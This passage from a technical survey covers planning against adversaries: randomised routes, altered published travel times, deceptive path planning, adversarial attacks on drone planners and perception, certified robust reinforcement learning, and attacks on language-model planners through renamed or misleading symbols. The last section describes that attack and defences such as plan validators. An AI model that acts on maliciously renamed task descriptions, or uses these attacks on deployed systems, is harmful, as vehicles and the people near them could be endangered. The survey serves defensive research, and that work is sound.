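| 1 | through A | A–T | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | through A, through B | A–T | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | through A, through B | A–T, B–T | 10.14 | 10.14 |

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the algorithm for problems such as steering a robot past sensors placed by an adversary. Horčík and colleagues combined it with Fast Downward and allowed 30 minutes per task. With the best of three heuristics, the planner found at least one optimal plan in 146 tasks, and the algorithm reached an equilibrium in 125 of them. It did worst in the data-network domain, where it reached an equilibrium in 3 of 12 tasks. Later rounds tend to take longer because mixing attacks gives the actions many different costs, which makes the search harder. In one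 task, the algorithm took 54 rounds and ended with a mixture of 14 plans.

In one test domain, a ranger looks for a poacher's snare in a park too large to cover in one day. In a small example with nine locations, two patrol routes together cover the whole park. A ranger who chooses between them with equal probability saves half the animals, even though the poacher knows the probabilities.

The ranger can announce the probabilities because they are already the best choice against a poacher who responds perfectly. *Discrete and Continuous ambush games* (2016) makes the same point about a traveller trying to avoid ambushes. An opponent who watches many trips can learn how often the traveller takes each route, but not which one comes next.

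The result of the draw must therefore stay secret until the adversary can no longer act on it. If the driver draws next week's routes in advance and the schedule leaks, the adversary slows A–T on the days when the driver goes through A and B–T on the others. The average cost rises to 11.57, which is worse than the 11 that the driver could have guaranteed by always going through B. Randomising also doesn't help against an attack on an action that every plan needs. Horčík and colleagues give the example of a tower in which one block must stand on another, so no plan can avoid an increase in the cost of that stacking action.

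When the defender's loss doesn't equal the attacker's gain, the defender may have another reason to prefer one plan. In another example from the same paper, a traveller who tosses a coin to choose between two roads pays 53 on average, of which a robber takes 50. A third road always costs the same 53, but the robber gets none of it.

### Publishing altered costs

A map operator that can't choose drivers' routes can still try to protect many of them by setting the travel times they see. *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks*, by Miller and colleagues, develops this defence against an attacker who closes roads to force traffic onto a chosen route. The operator publishes a travel time for each road, which may differ from the true one, and drivers take the route that looks shortest.

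Suppose the attacker wants everyone going from S to T to take S–A–B–T. With the true travel times, closing A–T and S–B is enough. The operator instead publishes a travel time of 4 for the road A–B, when the true time is 2. The attacker's route then appears to take 12, the same as the direct road, so the attacker has to close the direct road too. An attacker who can close only two roads gives up.

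This defence works because the drivers don't know the true travel times, though the attacker may know all of them. The operator can stop the attack without keeping anything secret from the attacker, by making it require a larger budget than the attacker has.

Miller and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the defender, rather than the attacker, moves first. The defender publishes the travel times. The attacker then works out which closures would make the target route the unique shortest one, and attacks if the budget covers them. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target or budget, so it uses a probability distribution for each.

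The defender minimises the expected sum of three terms: the average actual distance users travel, a penalty for the difference between the published and true lengths of their routes, and a penalty λ for a successful attack, multiplied by its probability. The second term has separate rates for overstating and understating the length.

Suppose 90% of drivers go from S to T and 10% from A to B, the attacker can certainly make two closures, λ is 3.7, and each unit of overstated length carries a penalty of 1.

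| | True costs published | A–B published as 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Misreported length | 0 | 0.2 |
| Successful attack | 3.7 | 0 |
| Total | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Drivers from S to T still take the route through A and see its correct travel time of 8. Only drivers from A to B see a false travel time. They take the same road as before but expect the trip to take twice as long as it does.

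### Why the best alteration is hard to find

Miller and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for a defender who first minimises the probability of an attack and then minimises the other costs. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of items, each with a weight and a value, have a total value of at least *U* and a total weight of at most *H*.

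Each item becomes a triangle on the map. One side is a direct road of length 1, and the other two sides form a detour whose total length is 1 plus the item's weight. The attacker's cost to close either detour road is the item's value. The triangles form a chain from *s* to *t*, and all users travel its full length. The attacker's target consists of all the direct roads.

If the attacker sees the true lengths, the target is already the shortest route, so the attacker doesn't need to close any roads. To make the attacker close a detour, the defender must make the direct road look at least as long as the detour, which adds the item's weight to the defender's cost. Understating the detour's length instead would incur a prohibitive penalty. The attacker's budget is *U* − 1, so the defence works only if the chosen items have a total value of at least *U*. A successful defence that adds at most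 *H* to the cost therefore exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

PATHDEFENSE, the algorithm that Miller and colleagues propose, therefore settles for a good answer. It starts with the true costs and repeats these steps:

1. For each possible target, compute the attack and find the shortest remaining competitor of the target route.
2. Calculate how much longer the competitor is. Adding this amount to any road that is on the target but not on the competitor would make the two equally long, so the attacker would have to break the competitor too.
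3. Try each such increase and recompute the probability of an attack over all targets and budgets.
4. Keep the increase that gives the lowest probability. If several tie, keep the one that makes the targets longest on average.

The algorithm stops when every target is the longest route between its ends, or when it reaches a limit on cost, attack probability or number of rounds. On the road network, the first attack closes A–T and S–B, and the competitor is the direct road, which is longer by 2. Adding 2 to S–A, A–B or B–T would work equally well by the rule in step 4. But adding it to S–A would make the route through A appear to cost 10 and send drivers through B, at a true cost of 9 instead of 8. The rule ignores users' costs, so the operator has to compare the total cost after each round and may prefer an early result to the last one.

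### Results on eight kinds of network

Miller and colleagues tested PATHDEFENSE on four kinds of artificial network with 250 nodes and about 1,500 edges, and on four real networks. They used one, two, four or eight possible targets and ran ten trials for each setting. The attacker's budget was random, and its average was the number of edges the attack needed without the defense.

PATHDEFENSE typically brought the probability of an attack below one in a million. In over 87% of cases, the cost to users rose by less than 5%. Doubling the attacker's average budget slowed the algorithm, but the final cost was similar.

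The comparison method, BigWeight, adds so much weight to every edge of every target that the targets look longer than any other route. The table gives the defender's total cost on the real networks with four targets that share their endpoints. The units differ between networks.

| Network | Nodes | PATHDEFENSE | BigWeight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | 500 | 11.45 | 18.59 |
| UK metro stops | 298 | 11.53 | 18.05 |
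| Contacts at a conference | 113 | 21.47 | 23.62 |
| Internet routers | 1,477 | 25.52 | 101.99 |

On the artificial networks, PATHDEFENSE's cost was 10% to 14% lower than BigWeight's in the same setting. The gap was largest for the routers, where many users can't avoid the altered edges and careful selection matters most. The metro also has few alternative routes, and the penalty for misreported lengths rose sharply there after about 100 rounds. PATHDEFENSE has no performance guarantee, so these results don't show how far from the best defence it could be on another network.

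The model assumes that the defender knows how the attacker computes the attack. Miller and colleagues tested greedy, approximate and optimal attackers, and the defender's cost was similar for all three. A cautious defender can prepare for the optimal attack, because no other method can succeed with a smaller budget. But computing that attack is NP-hard, and the defender's algorithm has to do it many times.

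A wrong list of targets is a more serious problem. Suppose the owner of a shop at B wants traffic to take S–B–T. Closing A–T is enough to achieve this, even if the defender publishes a false cost for A–B. The defender can add targets to the list, but each one may require more false figures.

The defence also fails for anyone who knows the true travel times. Closing A–T and S–B still makes S–A–B–T the best route in reality, so a commuter who knows the roads or uses a competing app will take it. The altered map can also harm the planners that depend on it. A robot with enough charge to cover a cost of 3 could drive from A to B, but its planner would reject the trip as impossible.

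### Hiding the destination

An adversary who doesn't know where the traveller is going can't tell which roads matter. But every move reveals something about the destination, so deceptive path planning tries to delay when an observer can work it out. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, assume an observer who considers several possible goals equally likely at first and expects the traveller to move efficiently. For each goal, the observer subtracts the path cost from the start to the goal from the path cost remaining at the traveller's current position. The observer then considers the goal with the lowest result most likely.

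Suppose the driver is going from S to T, but the observer thinks B is also possible.

| Driver is at | Result for T | Result for B | More likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | neither |
| A | 4 − 8 = −4 | 2 − 5 = −3 | T |
| B | 4 − 8 = −4 | 0 − 5 = −5 | B |

Going through A reveals the destination at the first junction. Going through B costs 1 more, but when the driver reaches B, the observer still thinks the driver is heading for the wrong goal. Masters and Sardina call B the last deceptive point of this route, because the true goal looks most likely at every position after it.

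No route can hide the destination all the way. At some distance β from T on the way to B, the two results are equal, so β − 8 = (4 − β) − 5 and β = 3.5. Within that distance of T, the observer always favours T. In general, β = (cost between T and B + cost from the start to T − cost from the start to B) / 2. With several false goals, the smallest β applies.

Whether the deception helps depends on how quickly the adversary can act. Suppose blocking a road takes 5 units of time. If the driver heads for A, the adversary has time to block A–T, but if the driver goes through B, the adversary learns the destination with less than 4 units left, which is too late. The deception doesn't help against an adversary who can block a road instantly, because they can wait until the destination is clear.

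Masters and Sardina compared four ways to plan a deceptive path on 50 problems based on video game maps, each with three false goals. They report the average path cost and the share of paths still deceptive at certain points before the distance at which the true goal becomes obvious.

| Method | Average cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path (A*) | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
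| Go to a false goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Go straight to the best last deceptive point | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but favour the false goal on the way | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, but avoid every revealing position | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting a false goal first added 74% to the cost of the shortest path. The last method was just as deceptive but added only 15%. It took much longer to compute because it tested each position during the search, but a planner that uses the same map repeatedly can store the results. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) makes the trade-off between reaching the goal and deception adjustable. Its planner minimises a weighted sum of a cost for each, follows the resulting plan for a short distance, and can change the weights before planning again.

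### Observers who expect deception

Masters and Sardina assume an observer who doesn't expect a trick, which they consider reasonable for a first encounter. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, study an observer who knows that the traveller may be deceptive. The traveller is heading for one of two possible goals. During each move, the observer commits resources, such as barriers, to one of the goals and can't shift them later. The amount committed equals the time the move takes, and the traveller tries to minimise the total committed to the true goal.

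The observer can use a simple rule without guessing the traveller's strategy. The observer tracks the closest the traveller has come to the more likely goal. On each move, the observer commits resources to that goal with a probability equal to the new progress towards it divided by the length of the move. Otherwise, the observer commits them to the other goal.

If T is the likelier goal, a driver going there gains nothing from deception against this rule, because the direct road and the routes through A and B all have an expected total of 8 units of resources. A driver who goes through A makes full progress on both roads and faces 4 + 4 = 8 units. On the road from S to B, the remaining distance to T falls from 8 to 4 during a move of length 5, so the probability is 0.8 and the expected amount is 4. The road from B to T adds another 4.

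A driver who is really going to B does much better. On the road from S to B, the observer commits resources to B with probability only 0.2, so the driver faces 1 unit on average. If the destination leaked, the observer would commit all 5 units to B. The driver would then gain nothing from a detour to hide it and could do no better than take the shortest route.

An adversary may act before it knows the destination. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) describes police who want to stop a fugitive but don't know whether the escape will be by bus, train or plane. Earlier methods kept the police still until they had inferred the goal, by which time it could be too late. The new method first moves them to a position that minimises the average cost of reaching the fugitive's possible goals. A deceptive route is then less useful, because the adversary has already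 used some of the extra time to get closer.

Pozanco and colleagues also look for facts that the opponent needs for every possible goal, since removing one of them makes the true goal unreachable without revealing which goal it was. On the road network, a driver leaving S must use one of three roads, so an adversary who can close all three can stop the driver without knowing the destination.

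## Planners that act on sensor data and learned models

Publishing false travel times misleads drivers because they plan with whatever times they receive. An adversary can exploit the same weakness in a self-driving car or drone, which builds its planning task from camera images and other sensor readings. Perception software turns each image into a position, a list of obstacles or an estimate of how slippery the road is, and a tiny change to the image can change that result a lot.

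Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe such a system as a loop:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *g*(*h*(*x*ₜ, *e*))).

Here *x*ₜ is the true state at time *t*, *e* stands for conditions such as fog, and *h* is the perception software. The controller *g* chooses the steering, throttle and braking, and *f* gives the next state. The controller receives only the output of *h*, so a perception error makes it choose an action that suits some other state. In one simulated scene in bad weather, the software missed a vehicle ahead. An error like this makes a planner treat an impossible action as possible. A wrong position gives the planner a false initial state, and snow misread as dry road makes fast driving seem safer than it is.

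An adversary can cause such errors without any fog. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the next car from 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and each value raises or lowers the estimate by 0.01 metres per unit. Changing every value by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-level scale, shifts the estimate by 6 metres if every change moves it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift it by about 1.5 centimetres. Real networks often behave almost linearly close to a given image, although they are not linear overall.

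### An obstacle in the worst place

Some planners fail even when every reading is correct. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, attacked drone planners that look for a smooth trajectory *x* by minimising

*w*₁*J*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*J*₂(*x*, *a*).

The first term penalises jerky movement and the second penalises coming close to obstacles, whose positions are *a*. The adversary is another robot in the same space. Its position is part of *a*, so by moving, it can change the function that the planner minimises.

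These planners start with a rough trajectory and repeatedly adjust it to lower a cost function. If an obstacle sits directly on the trajectory, the pushes to the left and right can cancel out. The trajectory can also settle between two obstacles, where every small adjustment raises the cost, even when a clear route exists elsewhere.

Even when the planner still finds a good trajectory, an adversary can make it take longer by raising the condition number of the function it minimizes. The condition number is the ratio of the function's highest curvature to its lowest. The direction of highest curvature limits the size of each step, so progress in the direction of lowest curvature is slow. With simple gradient descent, getting 99% of the way to the minimum in that direction takes about 44 steps if the condition number is 10, and about 4,600 if it is 1,000.

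The adversary can't calculate the condition number without access to the planner, so it watches how sharply the target turns after replanning and looks for positions that cause the largest turns. These are the results of 100 trials for each setting on a map crowded with obstacles:

| Planner and solver | Success without adversary | Success with adversary | With adversary and a higher collision penalty |
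|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | 98% | 10% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | 84% | 11% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | 88% | 16% | 44% |

In most failures, the target hit a fixed obstacle rather than the adversary. When the second robot instead flew along a random straight line, the target reached its goal 90% of the time. On a map with few obstacles, collisions were rare but the solvers needed more iterations, which can also cause a failure if the drone has to decide within a fixed time.

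A* on a grid doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps every alternative that could still turn out shorter instead of following a gradient from one starting point. A moving obstacle can lengthen the route or slow the search, but it can't stop the search from finding a route that exists on the grid. But a grid search returns a coarse path that a drone may not be able to fly at speed. The Fast planner normally uses a version of A* to find such a path, then smooths it by local optimisation, which can still fail. Vemprala and Kapoor suggest choosing from prepared manoeuvres or using a neural network instead. A network would avoid the iterative optimisation, but it would be sensitive to small changes in its input.

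### Choosing an action for every state a reading allows

Lütjens, Everett and How proposed a defence called CARRL in 2019, and *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extended it with new guarantees and tests. CARRL protects systems that choose actions with a learned value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward of taking action *a* in state *s*. Normally the system takes the action with the highest value in the observed state, so an adversary who shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian can make a robot steer into the pedestrian.

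CARRL assumes that the true state is within a distance ε of the observed state *ŝ*. It aims for the action with the best worst case over all those states:

max_{*a*} min_{‖*s* − *ŝ*‖ ≤ ε} *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Suppose a camera shows the driver at S no delay on A–T, but the reading could be too low by up to 3. The route through A then costs between 8 and 11 and the route through B costs 9, so under CARRL's rule the driver goes through B. If the reading could be too low by at most 0.5, the route through A would cost at most 8.5 and the driver would take it.

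This is the same calculation as for an uncertainty set of intervals, but a neural network makes the inner minimum hard to find. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum *z* and outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. CARRL passes the range of possible readings through the network layer by layer to bound each *z*. If *z* can range from −1 to 3, for example, the output is not linear because it bends at 0, so CARRL encloses it between two parallel lines, 0.75*z* and 0.75(*z* + 1). Once CARRL replaces every such unit with its lines, the lower bound on an action's value is a linear function of the state, and a formula gives its minimum.

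The exact calculation is NP-complete. Using the bounds increased the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds in one task and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in another. A slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as the faster one more than 99% of the time when ε was below 0.1.

CARRL also certifies a bound on how much worse its chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. The bound is the highest value any action could have minus the lowest value the chosen action could have. In terms of costs, the driver who goes through B loses at most 9 − 8 = 1. If the error is at most 0.5 and the driver goes through A, the bound is 8.5 − 8 = 0.5. The true loss is 0, because A is the best choice for every possible delay. The bound is too high because it subtracts costs that belong to two different delays.

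In the CartPole task, a system has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. An adversary who shifted each of the four readings by 0.075 reduced the average time upright from 200 steps to 105, while random errors of up to 0.5 reduced it only to 145. CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored the average to 200 steps under attack. In the video game Pong, the adversary moved the image of the ball down by up to 7 pixels, and CARRL did best when ε roughly matched the size of the shift.

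A large ε makes the system too cautious. In a pedestrian-avoidance task, rewards fell once ε exceeded about 0.2, and in one scenario with ε = 2 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues suggest very cautious actions can also lead the robot into states unlike its training data, where the learned values may be wrong. The certificate depends on these values being correct.

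The adversary in the sensor tests chose false readings to fool the original system, so an attack designed against CARRL might do more damage. The *Q* values also hold only if later readings are accurate, so the certificate bounds the loss from a single decision but not from a journey on which the adversary falsifies every reading.

### Bounding the reward of a whole run

Later methods bound the total reward. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review several that do this for the average reward, and extend one of them, ReCePS, to a defender who dislikes risk. They measure a policy by

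(1/β) log E[*e*^(β*R*)],

where *R* is the total reward and β is negative. For β close to 0, this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance. With β = −0.2, a policy that earns 0 or 21 with equal probability scores 3.4, while one that always earns 10 scores 10, although its average is lower.

The policy has to add random noise with standard deviation σ to each reading before it chooses an action. A false reading then changes only the probabilities of the noisy readings the policy receives. If the adversary's changes add up to at most ε, the probability of any event can change by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table applies this formula to the noise levels in the three experiments.

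| Experiment | Noise σ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.05 | 68% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 20% | 79% | 99% |
| Machine replacement | 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 68% |

If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by no more than the fraction in the table. When that fraction is near 100%, the bound is useless. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee, but the policy must then act on less accurate readings.

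The attacks within a budget produce a complicated set of probability distributions over possible runs. Li and colleagues replace it with a larger convex set, which contains every distribution within a distance ε′ of the one without an attack. The worst case over the larger set can't be better than the real worst case, so it gives a valid lower bound on the policy's score. Duality then turns the problem into a search for two numbers:

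max_{ξ > 0, η} ξ(η − E[φ\*(η + ε′ + *e*^(β*R*)/ξ)]).

The function φ\* depends on how the defender measures the distance between distributions. If the maximum is *v*, the certified score is (1/β) log(−*v*). The expected value is taken over runs without an attack, so the defender can estimate it by simulation. Once the defender allows for sampling error, the certificate holds with at least 99% probability.

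In the experiments, the certified bounds never rose as the budget grew. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher bounds than those trained for the average reward, even when the certificate covered only the average reward. The difference was especially clear with large budgets. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, but got worse at −0.8.

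In the machine replacement problem, for example, a machine's wear increases from 0 to 10, and maintenance costs 2 until the wear reaches 9, and 5 after that. The best policy maintains the machine once the wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers the threshold, so the policy is more likely to maintain the machine in time even if a reading is wrong. If the threshold is too low, the cost of frequent maintenance outweighs this benefit.

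The budgets that Li and colleagues tested are small for an attack that lasts a whole run. One of their two measures of an attack's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and their largest budget in Lunar Lander and CartPole was 1. In the CartPole tests of CARRL, the adversary shifted each of four readings by 0.075 at up to 200 steps, which comes to about 2.1 over 200 steps. Li and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the adversary changes only the first reading. They report that Kumar and colleagues proved in 2021 that attacks spread over a run can be reduced to this form for a related certificate, but they adopt it as an assumption.

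### Passing a certified range to a controller

Mistaking snow for sun can make a car crash, while the opposite error only makes it drive too slowly. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to connect certified perception with a robust controller. A network estimates road conditions from a camera image and gives the controller a range for the tyres' cornering stiffness, which depends on grip. The controller then picks the highest speed at which it can keep the car stable over that range.

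For a network that chooses between labels, they classify many noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent label. Each label has a safe set, made up of the answers that would make the car at least as careful. The label stays in the safe set for every change to the image of size up to

τ = (*v*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*Pₐ*) − Φ⁻¹(*P_b*)),

where *v* is the standard deviation of the noise, *Pₐ* is the probability of the most frequent label, and *P_b* is that of the most frequent label outside the safe set. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the brightness values.

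Suppose *v* is 0.5, and the classifier labels 60% of the noisy copies of a photo "heavy rain", 35% "snow" and 5% "sunny". Snow is a safe answer, so *P_b* is 0.05 and the certified size is 0.47. A conventional certificate, which requires the label to stay the same, would be only 0.16.

The table shows a measure of the car's instability, which was 0 on all three sets of images when there was no attack. For the certified system, the table gives the result at the best noise level.

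| Images | Ordinary system under attack | Certified system under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator | 200.00 | 6.36 |
| RTK road surfaces | 37.50 | 18.99 |
| RobotCar | 61.50 | 6.82 |

In a second version, the network estimates the stiffness directly, and its prediction is the median over the noisy copies. An attack of size *v* can't move the median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles. The controller receives this range, widened to allow for the network's ordinary errors. A larger attack makes the range wider, and the car slows down or, if necessary, stops. This version reduced instability from 200 to 0 on all three sets, at about the same speed as the ordinary version without an attack.

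The guarantee for the version with labels has a gap. The controller's theorem requires the true stiffness to lie in the range the controller receives. If the network labels a road with heavy rain as "snow", the controller receives a range of 20,000 to 40,000 newtons per radian, but the true value is between 40,000 and 60,000. Yang and colleagues treat this as safe because the car drives more slowly. A designer could close the gap by extending the range up to the highest possible stiffness. Both versions also need the prediction for the unaltered image to be right, or within a known error.

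Later work applies the same idea to position. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes a certified position and orientation for a camera from a single image of a target of known shape. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans the trajectory and the controller together, so that a vehicle can take a route on which its perception is more accurate. It kept a small simulated racing car safe in 100% of tests, compared with a reported 93% for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds only if the bound on perception error is valid.

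Miao and colleagues built a system without such a bound. It learns from data which true states could have produced each perception output, and its controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were true. They tested it in 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the ordinary system had violated a safety rule. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made trips 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to errors in the learned sets of possible states, which did not always contain the true state.

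### Changes that a pixel budget leaves out

All these certificates rely on a model, such as a learned value function or a description of how the car moves, and cover changes only up to a stated size. Physical changes can be far larger. One of the sizes Yang and colleagues certify is 1.19. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, changing every value by one step on the 256-level scale has a size of 1.5, and turning a single black pixel white has a size of 1.7.

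Harmless changes can be larger still. If neighbouring brightness values typically differ by 0.05, moving the camera's view by one pixel produces a change of size about 19, although the scene looks the same. A budget large enough to include this movement would also include many images that no camera could produce. The printed patches that made a bend look straight to a map-building system probably fall outside such budgets too, because they alter many pixels strongly.

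Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe uncertainty as geometric changes to the image instead of bounded pixel changes. They model how the image depends on the vehicle's state and compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach. A few numbers can describe a shifted view, but the guarantee excludes a sticker or an unexpected object unless somebody includes it in the model.

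### Language models as planners

A language model that plans from a written task description is sensitive to the names of actions, facts and objects, which conventional planners ignore. Replacing "drive" with a random string leaves the available actions, their costs and the valid plans unchanged. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) points out that two models can do equally well on standard tests but differ greatly in how much they rely on familiar names.

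Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in their 360 competition-style tasks with random strings. The table shows how many tasks each planner solved.

| Planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solved tasks, but it needed much more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (units of text). Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. Recognising them doesn't explain its good results, because it lost seven tasks overall in those four domains and seven in the other four.

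Renaming only some of the symbols also hurts performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 small block-stacking tasks. It solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half of the action and predicate names replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. With so few tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the success rate are 52% to 80% with the original names and 26% to 55% with all names replaced.

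The replacement names in these two experiments were meaningless. An adversary could instead choose misleading ones, for example by swapping the names of "load" and "unload". A defender can prevent this by using a conventional planner, or by having a language model write a program that does the planning. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) reports that such programs sometimes solved more tasks when the model had seen no meaningful names.

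A plan validator also limits the damage, because it checks each action's preconditions and whether the plan reaches the goal. In the tests by Debnath and colleagues, renaming led to malformed actions and actions that were impossible in the current state. A validator rejects both. The validator VAL also reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, according to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). The system can return this report to the model for another attempt, or give the task to a conventional planner. With a validator, an adversary who only changes names can cause delays and unsolved tasks, but can't get an invalid plan accepted.

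The validator can't detect that the task description itself is false. For example, it would accept a plan that uses the fictitious road from B to T. A missing effect is just as dangerous. One of the domains in *Testing the Planning Claims* models a hospital in which every transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. If the description omits this effect, the validator accepts a plan that puts the next patient in the dirty bed.

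A defender can catch the missing effect by giving the validator its own protected copy of the action descriptions. The initial state still has to come from current observations, so if camera data wrongly shows a dirty bed as clean, both the planner and the validator will use that error.
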